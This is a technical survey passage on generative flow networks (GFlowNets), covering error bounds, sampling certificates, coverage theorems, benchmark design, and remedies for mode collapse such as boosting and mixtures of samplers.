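Da Silva and colleagues start from a perfectly balanced network with total flow Z and disturb it in one place. They send a surplus δ along one edge into a state s* and let it run on to the finished objects beyond. The disturbed sampler is then a mixture. With probability Z/(Z + δ) it draws from the target as before, and with probability δ/(Z + δ) it follows the surplus to some object that lies beyond s*. Write D for the set of those objects, π(x) for the target probability R(x)/Z, and π(D) for the total target probability of D. The total variation distance from the target satisfies

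[δ/(Z + δ)] · (1 − π(D)) ≤ TV ≤ [δ/(Z + δ)] · (1 − min π(x)),

where the minimum runs over the objects in D. The sampler meets the lower limit when the surplus spreads over D in proportion to reward, and the upper limit when all of it ends at the least likely object in D.

How far an error in an edge's flow moves the sampler from the target depends on how much flow the edge carries. Suppose a tree has two branches at each of 10 levels and leads to 1,024 objects of reward 1. An edge at the top carries 512 units of flow, so a 10% surplus there is 51.2 units and moves the sampler between 0.024 and 0.048 from the target. An edge at the bottom carries one unit, so a 10% surplus there moves the sampler only 0.0001, at least 240 times less.

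The standard detailed balance loss weights every step of a trajectory equally. Da Silva and colleagues tried weighting each step by one over the number of finished objects still reachable after it. This gives the early steps less weight, even though errors there can do the most damage. They describe the weighting as a heuristic to stop any one step from dominating the loss. It sped up convergence on two of their four test problems and made little difference on the other two. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with the weighted loss on two four-dimensional grids. The sampler's distances from the target were about 0.94 and 0.96, against 0.14 and 0.34 with plain detailed balance. The theorem shows which errors matter most, but nobody has yet turned it into a reliable training method.

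### Targets that a standard graph network cannot represent

Some imbalance is permanent because the network can't represent the correct flows. Many GFlowNets build graphs, often with a graph neural network as the policy. Such a network summarizes each node by repeatedly combining the summaries of its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings look alike at every stage end up with identical summaries, even if they occupy different places in the graph. Standard networks of this kind can distinguish no more than the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure for comparing graphs. The policy must give the same probability to any two new edges whose end nodes have the same summaries.

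Da Silva and colleagues proved that this does no harm when the objects are trees, because suitable standard networks can then represent any target. For other graphs, they proved that no standard graph network can match the target exactly if the construction graph is a tree and, at some state, the policy can't distinguish two possible edges that lead to different total rewards.

The test case is a graph of eight nodes, each linked to three others. Because every node has the same number of neighbours, the standard network's summaries of all eight are identical. Adding one edge produces one of two structurally different graphs, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The network gave each a probability of 0.5, so it drew the lower-reward graph five times as often as it should have. Its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

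The trajectory balance loss would expose this failure. Even with the network's best estimate, Ẑ = 0.6, the log-imbalances are log 3 and −log 3, or about ±1.10, so the loss never falls below 1.21 however long training runs. Da Silva and colleagues fixed this by also giving the policy a summary of the graph that each action would produce. They proved that this "look-ahead" policy can represent every target that the standard policy can, and some that it can't. It takes more computation because it has to process every possible next graph.

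### When a small error produces a huge loss

A sampler's loss can be high even when its distribution as a whole is nearly right. Lei and colleagues consider a tree of equally rewarded objects, except for one whose reward is a tiny number ε. A fitted network draws that object very rarely. Then the object's reward rises to 1, as if the search had discovered a new mode. With three branches at each of 10 levels, there are 59,049 objects, so the old distribution is only about 0.000017 away from the new target. But if ε was one millionth, the loss on the new mode's trajectory is (log ε)², or about 191, while the loss on every other trajectory is zero.

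The proofs extend to any reward added to a fitted network. The total variation distance is at most the added reward's share of the new total, while the largest loss depends on the single object whose reward grew by the largest factor. The same arithmetic applies when a reward falls. If an object's reward drops from 1 to one millionth, the old sampler draws it about a million times too often, but the total variation distance is again very small.

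In training, one such trajectory can dominate a batch. Lei and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest loss in each batch to the sum of the others. On a grid with 16 positions per side, this ratio spiked when training first reached a new mode, and the average loss swung widely. Training was smoother on a grid with 32 positions per side because, under trajectory balance and flow matching, the sampler had typically concentrated on a single mode and seldom sampled trajectories that exposed its errors.

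### From every trajectory to every object

The strongest guarantee assumes that the log-imbalance of every trajectory is at most c in size, which is the same as a trajectory balance loss of at most c² everywhere. For every trajectory τ that ends at an object x,

exp(−c) ≤ Ẑ · P_F(τ) / [R(x) · P_B(τ|x)] ≤ exp(c).

Multiply through by R(x) · P_B(τ|x) and add up over all the trajectories to x. As in the proof for zero loss, the forward probabilities sum to P(x) and the backward probabilities sum to 1, so

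exp(−c) · R(x) ≤ Ẑ · P(x) ≤ exp(c) · R(x).

Adding this up over all objects shows that Ẑ lies within a factor exp(c) of Z. Dividing by Ẑ then gives

exp(−2c) ≤ P(x) / [R(x)/Z] ≤ exp(2c).

Every object's probability is therefore within a factor exp(2c) of its target. One factor of exp(c) comes from the trajectories to x and the other from the error in Ẑ. *CollabFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved this result for a GFlowNet that assembles teams of AI agents, and also showed that the total variation distance is at most tanh(c/2) and the KL divergence is at most 2c in either direction. From the same assumption, Lei and colleagues had derived a looser limit of 1 − exp(−2c) on the total variation distance.

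| c | Loss c² | Largest factor for one object | TV limit, Lei and colleagues | TV limit, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.11 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The graph network stuck at 0.5 and 0.5 satisfies these limits. Its log-imbalances have size log 3, so the guaranteed factor is 9 and the two limits on total variation are 0.89 and 0.5. The actual factor is 5, and the actual total variation distance is 0.4.

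A sampler can overproduce an object by nearly the full factor exp(2c) only if the object is rare. The object's own trajectories must carry too much flow while nearly all others carry too little, which can't happen if the object accounts for much of the total probability. Rare objects therefore benefit most from a pointwise guarantee.

Local losses give weaker guarantees. Under detailed balance, a trajectory's log-imbalance is the sum of its steps' log-imbalances, which can all have the same sign. If each step may be off by c and trajectories have up to L steps, Lei and colleagues have to replace c with Lc. With 20 steps, an error of 0.05 per step can add up to a trajectory error of 1, which raises the factor for a single object from 1.11 to 7.4.

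Huang and colleagues also account for errors in the reward itself. If every log-reward is accurate to within d and training raises rewards to the power β, then c becomes c + βd. The inverse temperature β therefore magnifies errors in the reward along with the differences between good and bad objects. For example, if all rewards are within about 10% of their true values (d = 0.1) and β is 10, even a perfectly balanced sampler could give some object a probability that is off by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

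*EvoSteer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same exp(2c) bound for another sampler that organizes teams of agents. This sampler has a different form of target, the distribution of a fixed reference policy reweighted by a positive function of the reward. The paper's bound on the total variation distance is tanh(c), which is looser than tanh(c/2).

In practice, nobody can verify that the log-imbalance is small on every trajectory, because training measures only the average loss. If each trajectory has probability at least p of being sampled in training, an average loss of A guarantees only that c is at most √(A/p). The painter of nine-pixel images from the previous section has about 186 million trajectories. Even if training sampled them all equally often, the average loss would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee that c is at most 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove a similar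 bound that accounts for trajectory length and also depends on the probability of the rarest trajectory.

### A certificate from a sample of trajectories

Lei and colleagues avoid checking every trajectory by drawing two random samples. They take n trajectories from the trained sampler. They also take m trajectories from the target, by drawing an object x with probability R(x)/Z and then a route to it from the backward policy. If all m + n trajectories have a loss of at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α,

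TV ≤ exp(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

The last two terms allow for bad trajectories that the samples missed. If trajectories with a larger loss had a combined probability b under the target, m independent draws would miss them all with probability (1 − b)^m, which is at most exp(−bm). This bound falls below α once b exceeds log(1/α)/m. The same reasoning applies to the sampler's draws. Both samples are needed because the sampler's draws can reveal objects it produces too often, and draws from the target can reveal modes it misses.

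With c = 0.05, 1,000 trajectories from each source, and α = 0.025 for an overall confidence of 95%, the first part is exp(0.1) − 1 = 0.105. Each of the other terms is log(40)/1,000 = 0.0037, so the certified distance is at most 0.113. Even unlimited samples would only lower this limit to 0.105. A smaller loss helps much more. With c = 0.01, the same number of samples certifies a distance of at most 0.028. When c is above about 0.35, the first part alone exceeds 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

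The size of the space doesn't appear in the formula, which makes the certificate attractive for combinatorial problems. But the certificate requires independent draws from R(x)/Z, and people train these samplers because they can't get such draws. Lei and colleagues could use the true target on their tree and grid problems. For RNA sequences, they used a stored set of the 10,000 best sequences found so far, so the certificate covers only the relative probabilities of objects within that set.

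They argue that such a partial certificate is nearly as good as a full one if the stored set holds almost all of the total reward and Ẑ matches the set's share. A collapsed sampler can pass the checkable part of this test. Suppose half of the total reward lies in a region that the search has never found, and the sampler is perfect on the other half. Every stored object then has zero log-imbalance, and Ẑ matches the reward of the known region exactly. The certificate gives an upper limit of 0.007 on the distance, but the true distance is 0.5. Ruling this out requires knowing that no large reward lies outside the stored set.

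Even a valid full certificate limits only the total variation distance, so a rare object can still appear far too often. The certificate also depends on keeping the loss small, which the spikes from new modes prevent. The remedy that Lei and colleagues propose, called reference flow, adds the same amount δ to the forward flow and the backward flow of a trajectory, which pulls their ratio toward 1. For the new mode with a loss of 191, adding δ = 1.54 cuts the loss to 0.25. The adjusted loss guarantees less in return. If it is at most c² everywhere, the limit on the total variation distance is

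(1 − exp(−2c)) · (1 + Δ/Z),

where Δ is the total flow added over all trajectories. Here Δ/Z is only about 0.00003, since a single trajectory needed help. Adding a fixed constant to every flow, which some training programs do for numerical stability, can make Δ so large that the guarantee becomes empty. In their experiments, training was to stop once the certified distance fell below 0.01. Only the simplest tree problem ever reached that point.

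### Average loss and coverage

The theorem that Hu and colleagues proved in October 2026 requires only a small average loss. It limits the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's distribution P and the target T:

KL(P‖T) + KL(T‖P) ≤ B · √(C · A).

A is the average trajectory balance loss over the training data. B is the summed absolute difference between the sampler's trajectory probabilities and the target's, which is at most 2. C, the coverage factor, is the largest value, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's share of B divided by its probability in the training data.

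The proof shows why coverage matters. Write P*(τ) for the target probability of a trajectory, R(x) · P_B(τ|x)/Z. For distributions over trajectories, the two divergences add up to

Σ [P_F(τ) − P*(τ)] · log [P_F(τ)/P*(τ)].

The logarithm equals the trajectory's log-imbalance plus log(Z/Ẑ), which is the same for every trajectory. This constant cancels because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. That leaves each trajectory's log-imbalance, weighted by the difference between its probabilities under the sampler and the target. The average loss instead weights trajectories by how often they occur in training, and C accounts for the change of weights. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in the same object cannot increase the divergences, so the limit also holds for finished objects.

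The bound is exact for the graph network stuck at 0.5 and 0.5. B is 0.8, the average loss is 1.21, and C is 1 if training includes both objects equally often. The bound is then 0.88, which equals the true sum of the divergences.

The bound can also be useless. In the red and blue example of the previous section, a network that never trained on "blue, then red" reached zero loss but drew red-blue 80% of the time instead of 50%. C is infinite there because the network and the target give different probabilities to a trajectory that never appears in the training data. If that trajectory made up one millionth of the training data, the average loss would be only about 0.000004, but C would be 500,000 and the bound would be 1.24. The true sum of the divergences is 0.42, far more than one would expect from such a small loss.

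When C is moderate, this is a guarantee against mode collapse, because KL(T‖P) grows without limit as a mode's probability under the sampler shrinks toward zero. But nobody can compute C on a large problem, since it depends on where the sampler and the target differ, which can't be determined without knowing the target. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of these differences cannot be obtained in practice.

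### Where training stops, and how fast it gets there

Training tends to stall where the gradient of the loss is near zero, even if the loss is not. Hu and colleagues therefore split the log-imbalance into a part that small changes to the network's parameters could reduce and a residual that they can't. If the coverage factor is finite and the parameters satisfy certain regularity conditions, a small gradient limits the first part, and the residual determines how much error remains. For a table with a separate entry for every flow or probability, the residual is always zero. In the stuck graph network, by contrast, the only useful parameter is Ẑ, which shifts both log-imbalances (1.10 and −1.10) by the same amount and so can't reduce them overall. The gradient is zero and the entire imbalance is residual.

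They also showed that when the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, the expected loss above this floor shrinks at least that fast. The upper limit on the KL divergences shrinks with the square root of the loss, so reducing that limit tenfold takes 100 times as many steps.

These rates hold for fixed training data, and for data that change with the policy if the changes don't undo too much of the progress from each update. Mixing in random exploration or replayed trajectories helps to meet this condition. If the backward policy learns from a separate objective, its updates must eventually shrink faster than the learning rate for training to reach the floor at all. To get the full rate, they must shrink like t^(−3/2), where t is the number of steps. A method that refits the backward policy to every new batch gets the full rate only if its adjustments shrink that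 quickly.

### From the trajectories seen to the ones never seen

The coverage theorem uses the average loss over the whole training distribution, but a training run measures the loss only on the finite set of trajectories it drew. Generalization theory studies the gap between these two averages. A neural network that fits millions of trajectories may do well on similar ones it has never seen, which is the main reason to use a network instead of a table, but it may do badly on them.

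Fresh draws from the training distribution help to check this, but the squared log-imbalance has no upper limit, so a sample can miss rare, large losses. A trajectory that appears once in a million draws with a loss of 191 adds only 0.0002 to the true average, and a test on 1,000 trajectories would almost certainly miss it. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain for measures that can't exceed a fixed value.

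Hu and colleagues review the existing results. In 2024 Krichel and colleagues proved that a GFlowNet's distribution is stable under small changes to the reward. Their theorem assumes that training has fully minimized the trajectory balance loss, that the backward policy is fixed and uniform, and that the two reward functions have the same total. They also tested networks on trajectories longer than those in training, but these experiments don't guarantee that networks can extrapolate in general.

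In 2025 a group that included da Silva proved PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit a model's error on new data using its error on the sample and a measure of how far training moved it from a starting guess. These bounds apply to a diagnostic, always between 0 and 1, that compares the sampler with the target on small subsets of objects. The group also bounded the total variation distance using an average squared log-ratio and a factor for the mismatch between distributions, so that bound also depends on coverage. Hu and colleagues caution that good coverage alone doesn't justify treating the measured loss as the true average.

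Extending a guarantee from subsets to the whole space makes it much weaker. An earlier guarantee by da Silva and colleagues for the same diagnostic includes a term equal to the largest error on any subset, multiplied by the number of objects and divided by the subset size. For 10⁷² graphs, this term makes the guarantee meaningless unless the sampler is already almost perfect.

### Assumptions that fail in real systems

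Coverage and the worst-case log-imbalance are unknown in any large application, but designers can check some other assumptions. The theorems assume, for instance, that the program uses the true probability of each action. Huang and colleagues show that this can fail when a language model writes actions as text and a filter blocks illegal continuations. Suppose only "aa" and "ba" are legal. The model starts with "a" 90% of the time and with "b" 10% of the time, then adds an "a" with probability 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Both legal strings have probability 0.09, so choosing between complete strings in proportion to their probability would give 50% each. A letter-by-letter filter forces the second letter to be "a" but doesn't change the probabilities for the first, so it produces "aa" 90% of the time. If training uses one set of probabilities, filtered or unfiltered, and the program samples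 from the other, the loss can be zero while the output is wrong.

The proofs also assume one fixed reward for each object. If the reward is random and training uses its logarithm, the sampler learns the geometric mean of the reward. Huang and colleagues compare a team that scores 0.1 or 0.9 equally often with one that always scores 0.5. Both average 0.5, but the ideal sampler gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.5, so it chooses the erratic team only 37.5% of the time. The result isn't proportional to the average reward, though the bias toward reliable options may be welcome.

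Extra terms in the loss can also change the target. A common one penalizes departures from a fixed reference policy. Huang and colleagues consider two objects of equal reward and a reference that picks the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. They show that any such penalty moves the best solution away from an even split. Their method instead uses the policy that collected the latest batch as the reference, so the penalty does not move a sampler that is already balanced.

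A plan's outcome often depends partly on chance. Zhang and colleagues' *EvoSteer* paper gives an example with a single legal action that succeeds half the time. The target gives successful histories more weight than failed ones, and at a typical setting it requires success 73% of the time. No policy can achieve this, because a policy can't control how its actions turn out. The paper proves that a policy can match such a target exactly only if, after each action, every possible outcome leaves the same expected reweighting factor for the rest of the history. A deterministic environment always satisfies this condition.

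## Benchmarks where the true distribution or its modes are known

When a problem is small enough for researchers to add up all the rewards, they can compare a trained sampler's probability of drawing each object with the target, R(x)/Z. But on a space of 10⁷² graphs, nobody can compute the coverage factor or check the log-imbalance of every trajectory. Benchmarks on small problems have exposed samplers that find many modes but visit them in the wrong proportions, and others that settle on a single mode.

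### Grids, sets, sequences and trees

Bengio and colleagues introduced the most common test, the hypergrid, in 2021. It is a grid with D dimensions and H positions along each side. The sampler starts in one corner, and each action either moves it one step along one dimension or stops. The cell where it stops is the finished object. The usual reward has three levels:

R(x) = R₀ + R₁ · [x is in a corner region] + R₂ · [x is on a peak],

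where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A cell is in a corner region if every coordinate lies in the outer quarter at one end of its range, and on a peak if every coordinate also lies in a narrow band there. A grid with D dimensions therefore has 2^D corner regions, each with its own peak.

*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) sets R₀ to 0.01, R₁ to 0.5 and R₂ to 2. On a two-dimensional grid with ten positions per side, these values give four peak cells with reward 2.51, 32 other corner cells with reward 0.51, and 64 cells with reward 0.01. The total reward Z is 27. The peaks hold 37% of the target probability and the rest of the corner regions hold 60%, so a sampler that visited only the peaks would be far from the target. On a similar grid with 16 positions per side, *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) treats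 matching the split of probability among the three reward levels as the main challenge, rather than locating the peaks. Lowering R₀ makes the peaks harder to find, because the sampler has to cross a wide stretch of cells with almost no reward to leave the first corner.

In the set task, the sampler adds items until the set reaches a fixed size. The bag task also allows repeated items. In sequence tasks, the sampler appends symbols to a string, and one common reward decreases as the string gets farther from the nearest of 60 hidden target strings. In tree tasks, the sampler joins species into evolutionary trees.

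How to compute the sampler's probability P(x) depends on the task. If the sampler writes a string from left to right, each string has one trajectory, and P(x) is the product of its step probabilities. If several trajectories lead to each object but the construction graph is small, dynamic programming computes P(x) exactly. It assigns probability 1 to the start state, then visits each state after its parents and divides that state's probability among its children according to the forward policy. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, did this for all 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes with two node colours, which took about ten seconds. For larger construction graphs, researchers estimate P(x) by averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x) over a few trajectories sampled backward from x.

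Another method is to draw many objects and count them, but the counts can be very noisy. Lei and colleagues scored their four-dimensional grids from 100,000 draws. With 32 positions per side, the corner regions contain 65,536 cells, and an exact sampler would draw most of them only about once. The reward formula implies that even an exact sampler would appear to be about 0.31 from the target in total variation. Detailed balance scored 0.34, so much of its measured distance is noise from the test. Trajectory balance scored 0.94, which noise can't explain. A sampler that covered one of the 16 corner regions perfectly and never drew from the others would be at that distance (1 − 1/16).

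### The flow-consistency test

Da Silva and colleagues designed a test called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS) for spaces that are too large to enumerate. It doesn't need Z, because it compares objects only with one another:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from a fixed policy and collect their finished objects into a set S.
2. Compute or estimate P(x) for each object in S, and evaluate its reward.
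3. Divide the probabilities by their sum over S and the rewards by their sum over S, which turns both into distributions over S.
4. Compute the total variation distance between these two distributions.
5. Repeat with many batches and average the distances.

If every set of the chosen size can be selected, the expected result is zero only for a sampler that draws exactly in proportion to reward. With sets of two objects, the test compares ratios of probabilities with ratios of rewards. With a single set that contains every object, the result equals the total variation distance.

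The first section described a sampler that gave four objects with rewards of 4, 4, 1 and 1 probabilities of 0.78, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. It got top scores on the common metrics despite neglecting B. Here is the test on all six pairs:

| Pair | Sampler's split | Correct split | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.975 / 0.025 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.475 |
| A and C, A and D | 0.89 / 0.11 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.09 each |
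| B and C, B and D | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.63 each |
| C and D | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |

The average is 0.32, close to the true total variation distance of 0.38, and the pairs with the largest distances all contain B.

On tasks small enough to enumerate, da Silva and colleagues found that the rank correlation between FCS and total variation distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. FCS took up to a thousand times less computation. Correlations this high mean that FCS ranks samplers in nearly the right order, which is enough to choose between training methods, but they don't let us use an FCS value to bound the total variation distance.

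The test can also miss rare objects that carry a lot of reward. Suppose a space of a trillion objects contains 1,000 whose reward is a billion times that of the others, so that they hold half of the total reward. A sampler that draws every object with equal probability is then 0.5 from the target. If the test draws its sets of 1,000 objects uniformly from the whole space, only about one set in a million contains a high-reward object. All the other sets show perfect agreement, so FCS will almost certainly be zero.

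### Perfect scores for the wrong distribution

Da Silva and colleagues used FCS to re-examine two GFlowNet variants. In the forward-looking variant, the network learns only a correction F̃ to hand-written scores. The other variant, LED-GFlowNet, learns the scores as well. In both, the flow into a finished object should equal its reward, so the correction should be 1 there. If the program doesn't enforce this, training can reach zero loss on every step while the sampler draws x in proportion to

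R(x) · F̃(x),

where F̃(x) depends on where training happened to settle.

Under sampling in proportion to reward, two objects with rewards 1 and 4 should appear 20% and 80% of the time. If leftover corrections of 1 and 5 multiply those rewards, the weights become 1 and 20, and the better object appears 95% of the time. The average reward of the draws is then 3.86, against 3.4 under the target. Because its average is above the target's, this sampler gets 100% on the common accuracy measure.

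The trained samplers behaved the same way. Both variants with unrestricted terminal flows found more high-reward objects than an ordinary GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance, and their best finds had higher average rewards. FCS showed that only the ordinary GFlowNet had learned the target. The accuracy measure ranked them in the opposite order:

| Task | LED, unrestricted | Forward-looking, unrestricted | Trajectory balance |
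|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| DNA sequences | 100% | not tested | 97% |

Da Silva and colleagues say they have significant reasons to believe some experiments in the original papers on these variants also left the terminal flows unrestricted.

The accuracy measure grew out of a comparison in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* between the average sampled reward and the target average. The sampled average began well below the target and sometimes never reached it, because the samplers drew too many low-reward objects. The shortfall was a useful sign of incomplete training. The paper also noted that its tests compared only the distribution of rewards, so they can't detect a sampler that draws one of two equally rewarded objects too often. Accuracy was later capped at 100%, which also hides any sampled average above the target.

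Mode counts can favour the wrong sampler even more strongly. Younis and colleagues' ten-dimensional version of the grid above has 1,024 peak cells among ten billion. Under the reward formula, those cells have only about 0.002% of the target probability, so an exact sampler would hit a peak about once in 50,000 draws and need some 390 million draws to find them all. A sampler that drew only peaks, each equally often, would need about 7,700 draws, although its total variation distance from the target is almost 1. The average reward of the best k objects has the same defect, since a sampler can raise it by drawing high-reward objects more often than the target distribution specifies.

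These measures suit a search for good candidates, and researchers still use them. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* counts distinct samples above a reward threshold as its primary metric and reports the average reward of the best 1,000. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* measures fit to the target with total variation on small grids, and separately measures discovery with the best 200 objects.

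When enumeration is impossible, practitioners often correlate log-probability with log-reward on a reference set. *GFlowState* (2026), a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, recommends that this set cover the full range of rewards, including low ones. However, correlation does not measure the slope. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* cites a molecule task in which log-probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log-reward. At that slope, a molecule with 100 times the reward appears only about 14 times as often.

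*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) argues that no single score captures every mismatch between the sampler and the target, so it combines several. One is recall, the share of target samples that lie close to something the sampler produced. Recall falls when the sampler misses a mode. Another score uses the region that holds 95% of the target probability. A calibrated sampler should put 5% of its draws outside that region, and the score penalizes both larger and smaller shares.

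### Why samplers stay near the first mode they find

Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain mode collapse by dividing the training loss into two parts. Let q be the share of training trajectories that end in hard-to-reach modes. Then

average loss = (1 − q) · (loss on easy modes) + q · (loss on hard modes).

The network learns the easy modes first, so the remaining error is on the hard modes. This error is weighted by q, the fraction of training trajectories that reach the hard modes. If q is one in a thousand, the error contributes a thousandth of its size to the average loss. When the trajectories come from the current policy, each improvement on the easy modes also sends more trajectories to them and lowers q further. Training on trajectories from other policies weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because those policies may rarely reach the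 hard modes either.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) tests samplers on a chain of 100 states. At each state, the sampler can stop or move on. Stopping at either end earns 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state 34% of the time. An untrained sampler that stops with probability 1/2 at every state reaches the far end about once in 10³⁰ attempts. As it learns the high reward at the first state, it stops there more often, so fewer attempts continue toward the far end. Training on trajectories from the current policy took about 190,000 trajectories to register the far end and had not converged after 200,000. Neither occasional random actions nor flatter action probabilities solved the problem.

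Malek and colleagues' remedy is a second GFlowNet that looks for trajectories the main one hasn't learned. Its reward for an object is

R(x) + λ · (the main network's loss on the trajectory).

The main network then trains on a mixture of its own trajectories and those of the second network, which leaves its target unchanged.

The grid errors look tiny because they are averaged over all cells. Multiplying them by the number of cells and halving gives the total variation distance. On every two-dimensional grid from 32 to 144 positions per side, ordinary trajectory balance ended 0.75 from the target, the same distance as a sampler that covers only one of the four corner regions. The loss-guided version ended 0.03 from the target on the smallest of these grids and 0.07 with 128 positions per side. An older method that rewards novelty instead of loss did about equally well.

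The loss-guided method had a clearer advantage on strings of balanced brackets, where a network can learn the rule from examples. Of the 1,430 valid strings of length 16, the loss-guided sampler produced 1,425 in 16,000 draws, the novelty method 473 on average, and ordinary training 23. At length 48, the loss-guided sampler produced 7,553 distinct valid strings and ordinary training 54. At length 24, however, ordinary training produced more, with 15,309 to the loss-guided sampler's 7,770. The gains also shrank on a less artificial problem, inferring from data which variables influence which others. With 13 variables, all three methods scored between 0.55 and 0.57 on a measure for which guessing gives 0.5.

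### Training on the reward that remains

Dall'Antonia and colleagues train several samplers one after another. Each new one targets the reward that its predecessors failed to cover. A trained sampler implies a reward for every object,

R̂(x) = the average of Ẑ · P_F(τ) / P_B(τ|x) over backward trajectories from x,

which equals R(x) where the flows balance and is zero for objects that the sampler can't produce. Suppose that two modes each have reward 4 and the first sampler covers only one of them perfectly. Its Ẑ is 4. The remaining reward R(x) − R̂(x) is then 0 for the covered mode and 4 for the other, so the second sampler has no reason to return to the first mode. To produce an object, the program picks a sampler with probability proportional to its Ẑ and runs it. Here it picks each sampler half the time, so the two modes appear equally often.

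Subtraction fails when an earlier sampler has overestimated a reward, because the remainder is negative and its logarithm is undefined. A flow-additive variant avoids this by adding the earlier estimate R̂(x) to the new sampler's flow and matching the sum to the reward R(x).

The main tests used a 31 × 31 grid with three target shapes. The samplers took 30 steps from the centre, and all versions trained for 10,000 epochs in total. The published errors are evidently averages over the 961 cells, since a single sampler's error on eight separated peaks is exactly what covering one of the eight would give. Converted to total variation, the results of the flow-additive variant without added noise are:

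| Target | One sampler | Two samplers | Three samplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight peaks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Rings | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Moons | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Adding one sampler nearly solved the rings and moons, but three samplers together still missed most of the eight peaks. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, adding samplers can't make the result worse. The small increases in the last column are within the variation between runs.

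On the task of designing short antimicrobial proteins, the paper reports that boosting found substantially more distinct high-scoring sequences in all conditions, but its results support this only for the subtraction variant. At the highest noise level, that variant found about 60,000 such sequences, a single sampler about 5,000, and the flow-additive variant fewer than 200. Results also varied widely between runs, and at a lower noise level a single sampler averaged 70,000 sequences with a standard deviation of 105,000.

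### Dividing the space among samplers

Boosting is slow because it trains samplers one after another. Younis and colleagues train K samplers at the same time and divide the space among them. For every object x, a classifier outputs K shares f₁(x), …, f_K(x) that add up to 1, and sampler k trains on the reward R(x) · f_k(x). The classifier learns to predict which sampler produced each object. As a sampler specializes in a region, the classifier gives it a larger share there, which makes it specialize further.

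The final mixture picks sampler k with probability proportional to its own partition function Z_k. If all the samplers are exact, the probability of x is

Σ (Z_k / Z) · (R(x) · f_k(x) / Z_k) = R(x)/Z,

because the shares add up to 1. This holds for any division of the space, so a bad classifier makes learning harder but doesn't bias the ideal result. In an extended version, MoGX, each sampler also sends up to 128 of its 1,024 trajectories per step to the samplers whose regions they fall in.

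The comparison gave every method the same total of 262 million reward queries, so each sampler trained for about 4,000 steps when there were 64 samplers, compared with 128,000 when there were two. The main baselines were independent samplers and data-parallel training, in which all processors share one policy and average their gradients. Data-parallel training in effect draws a larger batch from the same policy, so it mostly returns to modes the policy already reaches.

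On most of six ten-dimensional grids, the number of modes the mixtures found held steady or rose as K grew, while the number the baselines found fell, by up to a factor of ten on two of the harder grids. On the sparse grid, no method gained from more samplers. Its 1,023 modes are single cells among about a trillion, and dividing up the space does not help until some sampler has reached a rewarding cell. Only an evolutionary baseline found every mode on this grid, and only with eight or fewer agents.

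In a plant-breeding task based on a wheat genome map, samplers search for combinations of genes that meet a target profile. With 64 samplers, MoGX found 39% of the 1,024 optima, independent samplers found 31% and data-parallel training found 20%. When its samplers did not exchange trajectories, MoGX only matched independent samplers. The space has 2²⁰ objects, about a million, and the budget allowed 250 queries per object, so listing every object would have found all the optima with 0.4% of the queries. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how narrowly trained samplers concentrate than of efficient search. The optima also differ in reward, so even an exact sampler would not draw them equally often.

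The advantage also depends on the training loss. Most experiments used trajectory balance. With subtrajectory balance, independent samplers got only slightly worse as K grew, and on one of the harder grids all four methods were within 7% of each other. With detailed balance, MoGX did worst on that grid. Younis and colleagues conclude that the large gains depend on how badly the baselines deteriorate under trajectory balance.

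### Modes found and modes sampled

The mixture results are cumulative counts of every mode that any sampler reached during training. They include modes reached only once and don't fall when a sampler later stops producing a mode. Lei and colleagues counted modes both during training and in 100,000 draws from the finished sampler. Their task was to generate RNA sequences of length 14, with 8,967 modes among the 268 million possible sequences. They defined a mode as a sequence in the top 0.01% by reward that also passed a filter for near-duplicates.

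| Training method | Modes found in training | Modes in 100,000 draws afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 1,990 | 499 |
| Trajectory balance | 3,206 | 592 |
| Adaptive Teacher | 5,397 | 605 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 3,483 | 704 |

Adaptive Teacher also uses a second policy to seek out trajectories with high loss. It found 55% more modes during training than Stable GFlowNets, Lei and colleagues' own method, but produced 14% fewer afterwards. The counts drop between the columns partly because the number of final draws was limited, but that can't explain why the two methods switched order. Extra exploration put more modes into the training data, but the final policy didn't produce them as often.

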